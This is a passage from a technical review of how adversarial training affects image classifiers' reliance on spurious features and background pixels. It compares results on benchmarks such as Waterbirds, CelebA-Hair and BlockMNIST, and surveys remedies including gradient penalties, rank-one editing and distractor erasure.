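Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most that an attacker can shift the prediction. For an L-infinity attack, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an L2 attack, it is the length of the weight vector. For an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute value of any weight.

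Suppose a spurious feature is a near-copy of the one core feature. The model can put all its weight on the core feature, or split it between the two and lose a little accuracy. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift the prediction.

| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, spurious 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core 0.5, spurious 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
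| Core 0.5, spurious 0.17 (a feature three times as large) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Sharing the weight between the two features protects against L1 and L2 attacks because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. It gives no protection against an L-infinity attack when both features have the same scale, because the attacker can change both by the full budget. If the spurious feature takes values three times as large, a third of the weight gives the same contribution. The same pixel change then does less damage, so sharing also helps against L-infinity attacks.

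Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically for five features, two core and three spurious. With L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. With L-infinity attacks, the model did not use the spurious features unless they had a larger scale. When the researchers then changed how the spurious features correlated with the core ones, performance fell more for models that used both kinds than for models restricted to core features.

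They note that their theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This holds reasonably well for backgrounds but not for an object's colour. The theory also covers only linear models with unlimited data, and it doesn't explain why L-infinity training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds in their experiments with real networks.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They trained a linear classifier on a core and a spurious feature, attacked the training data with one gradient step, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the class. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. L-infinity perturbations improved it when the spurious correlation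 was moderate, and also when the correlation was strong, provided the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one did.

A simple example shows why separation could matter. Suppose the two classes average 2 and −2 on the core feature, and 1 and −1 on the spurious one. An L-infinity attack of 0.5 shrinks these averages to ±1.5 and ±0.5, so the core feature's advantage grows from 2:1 to 3:1. If the spurious feature starts with the larger averages, its advantage grows instead. An L2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it most reduces the averages of the feature the classifier relies on most.

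Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on synthetic data. They note that nobody has a good way to measure how clearly each feature in a photograph separates the classes.

### Twenty models on five benchmarks

To test real networks, Moayeri and colleagues used ten ResNet18s and ten ResNet50s, all publicly available models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. For each design, five models were trained with L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Moayeri and colleagues also included an ordinary model of each design for comparison.

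| Benchmark | What it tests | L2-trained models | L-infinity-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual places and positions | lose more accuracy | lose more accuracy |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or the background, 10 classes | relatively less sensitive to the object | relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions, 1,000 classes | relatively less sensitive to core regions | no consistent change |
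| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds swapped within or across classes | larger drop in 9 of 10 | larger drop in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds | larger drop in 10 of 10 | larger drop in 6 of 10 |

ImageNet-9 gives the most direct evidence on backgrounds. One set of images shows each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and a second set uses random backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy comes from breaking the link between object and background. The ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while the ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

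Adversarially trained models are generally less accurate, which complicates the comparison. The ordinary ResNet50 has 75.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the one trained with the largest L2 budget has 56.1%. *Corner Cases* (2025) mentions earlier work that found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, so some of the effect might come from low accuracy rather than from adversarial training itself.

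But lower accuracy can't easily explain the difference between L2 and L-infinity training. The ResNet50 trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an accuracy of 54.5%, slightly lower than the one trained with an L2 budget of 5, and the models at smaller budgets form similar pairs. Yet the L2 models more often had larger background gaps, as the theory predicts.

Moayeri and colleagues also controlled for accuracy with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to whole images without breaking the link between objects and backgrounds. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all the models. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

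The researchers attribute the ObjectNet result to spurious features, but ObjectNet changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint as well as the background, and a chair seen from below is hard to recognize against any background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a similar problem with a benchmark of animals in unusual surroundings, where many of the errors that the benchmark's creators attributed mainly to backgrounds came from viewpoint, size or confusion between similar classes.

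The Waterbirds and RIVAL10 results are also limited because Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer for the task. The results therefore show which features the new layer could easily use, but the original ImageNet classifier might have weighted those features differently.

The experiments on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M come closest to a test for leakage, because the random noise they use is not itself a background cue. An MNIST experiment in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* used a similar measure and found the opposite, that adversarial training made a network relatively less sensitive to a distractor letter. Unlike the backgrounds in RIVAL10, the letter had no connection to the class, so the two results are compatible if adversarial training suppresses responses to uninformative regions but keeps or strengthens responses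 to predictive ones.

Another experiment supports the idea that spurious features can make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, with each colour correlated with half of the classes, and trained ResNet18s on them with standard training. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. As the correlation's strength changed, accuracy under attack varied up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, so a standard attack could not erase it.

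### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can still have high average accuracy if most test images pair that feature with its usual class. Researchers therefore group the images by class and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy of any group. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) describes this worst-group accuracy as the standard measure of reliance on spurious attributes.

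Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-34 networks on two datasets with spurious features. In CelebA-Hair, the classes are blond and dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background, and 95% of the water birds in the training set appear against water. Besides the gradient penalties, they tested Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and score matching, which Srinivas and Fleuret used to make logits better estimates of how typical an image is.

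| Training | CelebA-Hair, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.90% ± 8.69 | 62.90% ± 0.10 | 94.90% | 87.70% |
| Group DRO | 59.44% ± 5.98 | 63.60% ± 0.17 | 94.96% | 87.60% |
| Score matching | 59.78% ± 7.56 | 58.19% ± 1.55 | 93.46% | 85.64% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.66% ± 3.63 | 58.18% ± 1.22 | 92.12% | 85.50% |
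| Marginal-density penalty | 85.62% ± 5.36 | 63.78% ± 2.83 | 92.30% | 86.48% |
| Marginal-density penalty and Group DRO | 82.98% ± 4.69 | 73.82% ± 2.27 | 93.62% | 90.52% |

The input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 33 points on CelebA-Hair but lowered it by almost 5 on Waterbirds. The marginal-density penalty produced a similar gain on CelebA-Hair, but its 0.88-point improvement on Waterbirds is well within the variation between runs. Penalizing a network's sensitivity to small changes can evidently help against one spurious feature and make results worse with another.

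The location of the spurious feature may be part of the reason. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* distinguishes Waterbirds, where the misleading cue is in the background, from CelebA, where it is part of the object. A network can use a cue that covers many pixels while keeping the gradient on each pixel small. If a cue brightens $n$ pixels by $d$ each, the logit's gradient must have a length of at least $1/(d\sqrt{n})$ for the cue to raise the logit by 1. A cue covering 10,000 background pixels therefore needs a gradient only a tenth as long as a cue covering 100 pixels on the bird does, so a penalty on the gradient's length favours the background cue.

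In CelebA-Hair, the hair covers a large area and many signs of gender are smaller facial details, so the same penalty may favour the correct feature. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could vary the size of the birds and see whether the penalty does less harm when they fill more of the picture.

Differences in training may also have affected the results. Yang and colleagues balanced every training batch so that all four groups counted equally, which made each image of a blond man count about 29 times as much as it would have otherwise. Gender no longer predicted hair colour within a batch, but the network could memorize the few blond men it saw over and over. If the penalty mainly made memorizing harder, the gain on CelebA-Hair would be weak evidence about reliance on gender. The researchers also lowered the learning rate tenfold for the networks with penalties but not for the ordinary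 ones.

Worst-group accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to spurious features. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that adversarial training widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. Groups in a harder class will score lower whatever their backgrounds. Comparing groups within the same class, such as water birds on water and water birds on land, avoids this problem.

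Yang and colleagues don't report any attacks on the CelebA-Hair and Waterbirds networks, so we can't tell from the table whether the networks with higher worst-group accuracy were also more robust. On Waterbirds, though, the penalty's effect is in the same direction as the effect of adversarial training reported by Moayeri and colleagues.

### Reliance on a few pixels

L-infinity training also concentrates the network's attributions on a few pixels, a side effect that Duan and colleagues named the "inequality phenomenon". In *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) measured this with the Gini value, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all pixels have equal attribution and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all of it. If a tenth of the pixels shared all the attribution equally,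 the value would be 0.9.

| Dataset and training | Gini value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.530 | 77.56% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.666 | 57.62% | 24.61% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 0.544 | 87.32% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet-100, PGD | 0.933 | 70.74% | 33.28% |

A value of 0.933 would result if about 7% of the pixels shared all the attribution equally, and a value of 0.544 if about 46% did. The effect is much stronger on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, than on CIFAR-100.

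To test whether this concentration makes networks fragile, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the pixels with the highest attributions or covered the areas around them. On ImageNet-100, the adversarially trained ResNet18 had an error rate of around 70% under the noise. It was more vulnerable than the ordinary network to both changes, and even to noise on randomly chosen pixels. These changes exceed the small L-infinity budget used in training, so robustness within that budget doesn't guarantee robustness to them. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network withstood both the targeted noise and the covering better than the ordinary one.

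Robustness doesn't seem to require such extreme concentration. Chen and colleagues repeated the adversarial training with an extra term that pulls the network's input gradients toward the direction of an ordinary network's. On ImageNet-100, the strongest version lowered the Gini value from 0.933 to 0.694, while robust accuracy fell only from 33.28% to 31.20%. The error rate under targeted noise dropped to around 10%.

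The inequality phenomenon is another reason to be cautious about clean-looking attribution maps. If a network concentrates its attributions on a few pixels, most of the background will look dark even if some of those pixels are in the background.

### Vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from ResNets trained on labelled photographs. Newer systems such as CLIP learn from images paired with text and classify a picture by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog". Researchers have made robust versions by training CLIP further on attacked images.

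*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six robust versions of CLIP, on difficult images that contain no pixel-level attack. One set, RTA-100, has 1,000 pictures of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog". Another, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 models consistently misclassified. The robust CLIP models scored 31.6% on RTA-100 and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP on both, although the two kinds had comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

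The result on RTA-100 fits the idea that robust models can rely more on spurious features. Words visible in web images often match the captions, so they are useful cues in training, and large printed letters remain legible after small pixel changes. The result on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because its photographs can be difficult for many reasons besides misleading backgrounds. Jia and colleagues also compared model families that differ in design, so factors other than adversarial training may have contributed.

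SigLIP2, a family of models trained with a different loss and differently selected data, did best overall without adversarial training. This agrees with earlier research cited in *Corner Cases* that found a model's training data influences its reliance on spurious features more than its training method does. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions do better still. But they do much worse with text in images and with ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

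As of late 2026, there is fairly strong evidence that adversarial training against L2 attacks makes ResNets rely more on backgrounds. The evidence for L-infinity training is mixed, and Wang and colleagues' theory suggests that the effect depends on the data. For vision-language models, existing results don't separate the effect of backgrounds from other difficulties. A more direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one CLIP model on clean images and on images attacked with various L2 and L-infinity budgets, then compare their accuracy on each group in Waterbirds and CelebA-Hair.

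## Ways to reduce leakage

PGD training is a useful standard for judging other remedies. On the BlockMNIST MLP, it cut the leakage score by more than a third with almost no loss of clean accuracy, without anyone specifying which part of the image was irrelevant. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, because each weight update first requires a multi-step attack. Other remedies need less computation or act on the irrelevant region directly, but some require knowing where that region is.

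### The marginal-density penalty

Yang and colleagues add the size of the marginal density's log-gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\left\| \frac{\sum_j \nabla_x e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} \right\|_p$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training has to differentiate this gradient again, with respect to the weights, so each update takes more computation than an ordinary one. But the method doesn't require attacks or information about regions.

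Computing the fraction directly causes trouble, because a logit of 89 already gives an exponential too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the direct version became unstable early in training. Their stable version picks any class $i$ and subtracts the gradient of its log-probability from the gradient of its logit:

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x \log p_i(x)$$

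Software can compute log-probabilities safely by first subtracting a constant from all the logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each about 2.41 below its logit.

The stable version needs two gradient computations. A faster version subtracts the two outputs first, then computes one gradient. This step is exact, because the gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients, although Yang and colleagues present it as an approximation based on a Taylor series.

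All three versions therefore penalize the same quantity. Any differences in their results must come from rounding, chance or details of the code that the formulas don't show. On the MLP, the leakage score was 2.259 with the direct version, 2.289 with the stable one and 2.483 with the fast one. On ResNet18, the stable and fast versions scored 3.057 and 3.408. If these gaps are due to chance, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two training methods is weak evidence that their leakage differs.

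The PGD-trained MLP's score of 2.313 falls within the range of the three versions' scores, so the penalty has no clear advantage over PGD training in reducing leakage. The networks with the penalty were also less accurate on clean images, misclassifying between 5.78% and 6.95% of them, compared with 1.03% for the PGD-trained network.

Users can trade leakage against accuracy by adjusting $\lambda$ and $p$. Yang and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can make the network less sensitive to features in general, which hurts its overall performance. The main comparison used $p = 2$, so a smaller $p$ could probably bring the score below 2.259, with some loss of accuracy.

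The penalty had less effect on larger networks. It lowered the leakage score by 38% on the MLP, but by at most 26% on ResNet18 and 16% on VGG11. Yang and colleagues attribute some of ResNet18's difficulties to batch normalization, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over the current batch of training images. One image's output then depends on the other images in the batch, which distorts the gradient. But batch normalization can't fully explain the weaker effect, because the penalty reduced leakage even less on VGG11, whose standard form doesn't use it.

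The penalty gives only modest robustness on photographs. It raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 4.92% to 15.19% against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, without reducing clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues themselves consider adversarial training the better defence when enough computing power is available.

### Editing a trained network

Rank-one editing repairs feature leakage in a trained network without retraining it. Yang and colleagues applied it to BlockMNIST in 2026. Their method can work with a single image that contains the artifact and a cleaned copy of that image.

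The method treats a layer of the network as a memory. The layer's weights $W$ turn the features arriving at one location, called the key $k$, into output features, called the value $v = Wk$. The image with the artifact supplies a key $k^*$, and the cleaned image supplies the value $v^*$ that the layer should have produced. The edit changes the weights so that $k^*$ leads to $v^*$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

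The columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer receives from its training images, and the vector $\Lambda$ brings $W'k^*$ as close as possible to $v^*$. The change has rank one because every row of $W$ changes by a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k^*$.

The matrix $C$ helps keep the edit from changing what the layer has already learned. Suppose digit strokes activate only the first of two features, while the null pattern activates both equally. Then $C^{-1}k^*$ points along the second feature alone, so the edit changes the response to the null pattern but not the response to strokes. If strokes and the null pattern activated the two features in the same proportions, no edit of this layer could change one response without changing the other.

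The best layer to edit varies by network. To find it, Yang and colleagues gradually turn the image with the artifact into the cleaned one and compute integrated gradients for the features of every layer. Each layer's attributions add up to the same total change in the output, so the layers are comparable. They combine each layer's attributions with the editing direction $C^{-1}k^*$ and edit the layer with the largest result. They repeat this until the outputs for the two images are close enough or the loss in overall accuracy reaches a set limit. In tests on other datasets, the first layer chosen was the best one in 80% of the ResNets and half of the EfficientNets.

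On BlockMNIST, they compared editing with fine-tuning, which retrains only the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Leakage score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 3.597 | 99.17% |
| Trained with IG-SUM | 3.417 | 94.14% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 2.929 | 98.67% |
| Edited in the last layer, 1 cleaned image | 2.655 | 98.97% |
| Edited in the selected layers, 1 cleaned image | 2.417 | 99.03% |

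Editing the selected layers using one cleaned image lowered the leakage score by a third and reduced accuracy by only 0.14 points. PGD training produced a similar score in the 2024 experiments but required training a whole network on adversarial examples.

The comparison is biased towards editing because the edit targets the null pattern and the leakage score measures attributions to that same pattern. A network that has learned to treat the pattern as blank could still respond to faint strokes of a 7 in the same place, which would be leakage in the original sense.

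In their theoretical argument for editing, Yang and colleagues also assume that the network was trained on both clean images and images with the artifact. Every image in standard BlockMNIST contains a null block, so the network is not trained on images without one.

Cleaning photographs takes more work. In a set of skin-lesion images, some benign lesions have coloured patches next to them, which networks learn to use as a sign that a lesion is benign. Yang and colleagues covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Before editing, the network was 26 points more accurate on images with patches than on clean ones. Editing the network with ten cleaned images reduced this gap to 1.5 points. The method doesn't need exact outlines of an artifact, but someone has to recognize the artifact and remove it.

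### Learning which regions to ignore

Distractor erasure tuning, by Bhalla and colleagues, finds the irrelevant regions without human labels. It starts with a trained network and alternates between two steps. The first step looks for the smallest part of each image that is enough to keep the output nearly the same when a uniform colour replaces the rest. The second step adjusts the network to minimize

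$$\big\|p(x) - p(x_m)\big\|_1 + \lambda\,\big\|p_0(x) - p(x)\big\|_1$$

Here $x_m$ is the image with everything outside the kept part erased, and $p_0$ gives the original network's class probabilities. The first term reduces the erasure's effect on the network's output, and the second keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones. The method keeps a smaller part of the image each round.

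Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Hard MNIST, where each image has a large digit on a coloured background, plus smaller digits and noise patches that are irrelevant to the label. They erased everything except the large digit and added up the changes in the class probabilities. The average total was 0.107 for the original network and 0.027 for the tuned one. This measure avoids several of the leakage score's weaknesses.

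A network trained on randomly masked images scored 0.167, worse than the original, so the choice of regions to erase during training seems to matter. But the tuned network had an advantage because its training erasures were much like those in the test.

A network's output can also stay the same when a pattern is erased, yet change when the pattern's brightness changes slightly. Suppose a logit includes the term $n(1-n)$, where $n$ is the brightness of the null pattern. The term is zero when the pattern is absent ($n=0$) and at full brightness ($n=1$), where its slope is −1. Distractor erasure would then leave the network sensitive to small changes in the pattern even after removing its reliance on it.

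The method isn't meant to remove spurious features. Bhalla and colleagues count anything that predicts the label as part of the signal, so a network that recognizes cows by their pasture could keep doing so.

Distractor erasure requires the original network, its training data, and a separate mask for every image. Bhalla and colleagues showed that fewer images can be enough. On Hard MNIST, they tuned a network on 1,500 unlabelled images instead of the 8,835 training images. Erasing 90% of the pixels in the test images then lowered its score only from 97.7% to 96.2%.

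The robustness tests used only random noise, so they do not show how well the network would withstand an adversarial attack. On Hard MNIST, the tuned network was usually more accurate than the original, for example 96.1% against 89.2% under moderate Gaussian noise. On CelebA, it did worse than the original under the strongest Gaussian noise.

### Penalties on marked regions

If someone marks the irrelevant pixels, training can penalize the gradients there and leave the rest of the image alone. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) adds this term to the loss for each image:

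$$\lambda \sum_d \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k(x) \Big)^2$$

Here $A_d$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. Because the term uses log-probabilities, a function shared by all the logits cancels out, so a network can't lower the penalty by changing that function. With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty is

$$(p_2 - p_1)\,\nabla_x (f_1 - f_2)$$

As the network becomes more confident, this approaches the full gradient of the difference between the logits, apart from its sign. The penalty therefore works best on confidently classified images, where the loss gradient nearly vanishes. With more than two classes, though, the responses of rival classes can cancel, as in the marginal-density penalty.

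A small gradient at the training image does not guarantee a small gradient nearby. For this reason, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest gradient that any limited change to the marked pixels can produce:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi) \big\|_2$$

The mask $m$ selects the marked pixels. If this maximum is 0.1 for a budget of 2, changing those pixels within the budget shifts the output by at most 0.2.

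Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways, using random samples, a search similar to PGD, and a guaranteed upper bound. But their published procedures measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the original image, not how large it becomes. A constant response to the marked pixels would therefore add nothing to the penalty. The summing network in the ten-coordinate example has such a response on the empty positions, and it leaks fully.

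The penalties worked well on Decoy MNIST, where a grey patch reveals the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with a penalty applied only at the training images, 89.5% with the PGD-like search and 94.7% with the guaranteed bound. But the patch is a spurious feature, so these results don't show how well the penalties would reduce leakage.

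A test on Salient ImageNet comes closer to measuring leakage, because it compares a network's sensitivity to changes in the core region with its sensitivity to changes in the masked region. The PGD-like version raised relative core sensitivity from 48.48 to 68.51, while accuracy stayed at 99.10%.

The main difficulty is marking the images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) warns that making masks by hand can be impractical. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough, and that their quality matters more than their number. Masks for BlockMNIST would need no manual work because the null block's position is known, but BlockMNIST is not among the six datasets that Ghitu and colleagues used.

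### Tests of both leakage and robustness

| Remedy | Needs to know the irrelevant region | Leakage score on BlockMNIST | Attacks on the same networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | no | 2.313 | PGD, 20 steps |
| Marginal-density penalty | no | 2.259 | PGD, 20 steps |
| Rank-one editing | yes, to clean at least one image | 2.417 | none |
| Distractor erasure | no | none reported | none, only random noise |
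| Penalties on marked regions | yes, for a share of the training images | none reported | none |

Only PGD training and the marginal-density penalty have been tested for both leakage and resistance to adversarial attacks on the same networks. The attacks in those tests were fairly weak. Yang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, which is stronger, but only on datasets where they did not measure leakage.

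Some newer adversarial training methods use information about which parts of an image are important. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) prevents the attack from changing those parts during training. It evaluates the networks with AutoAttack at L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, allowing the attack to change any pixel. On BlockMNIST, protecting the digit would concentrate the training attack on the null block, so training would directly penalize harmful responses to faint strokes there. This would be a promising way to reduce leakage, but it requires knowing where the digit is.

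*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines PGD training with a term that pulls the network's attribution map toward a mask of the important regions. On wildlife photographs from one camera location, the resulting network was 42.4% accurate under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, while every other method in the comparison scored below 4%. The comparison did not include plain PGD training, so much of the gain may come from the adversarial training itself.

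To avoid marking images by hand, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of each image as its mask, which treats bright areas as important. On BlockMNIST, the mask would include the bright lines of the null pattern as well as the digit, so this method could increase leakage.
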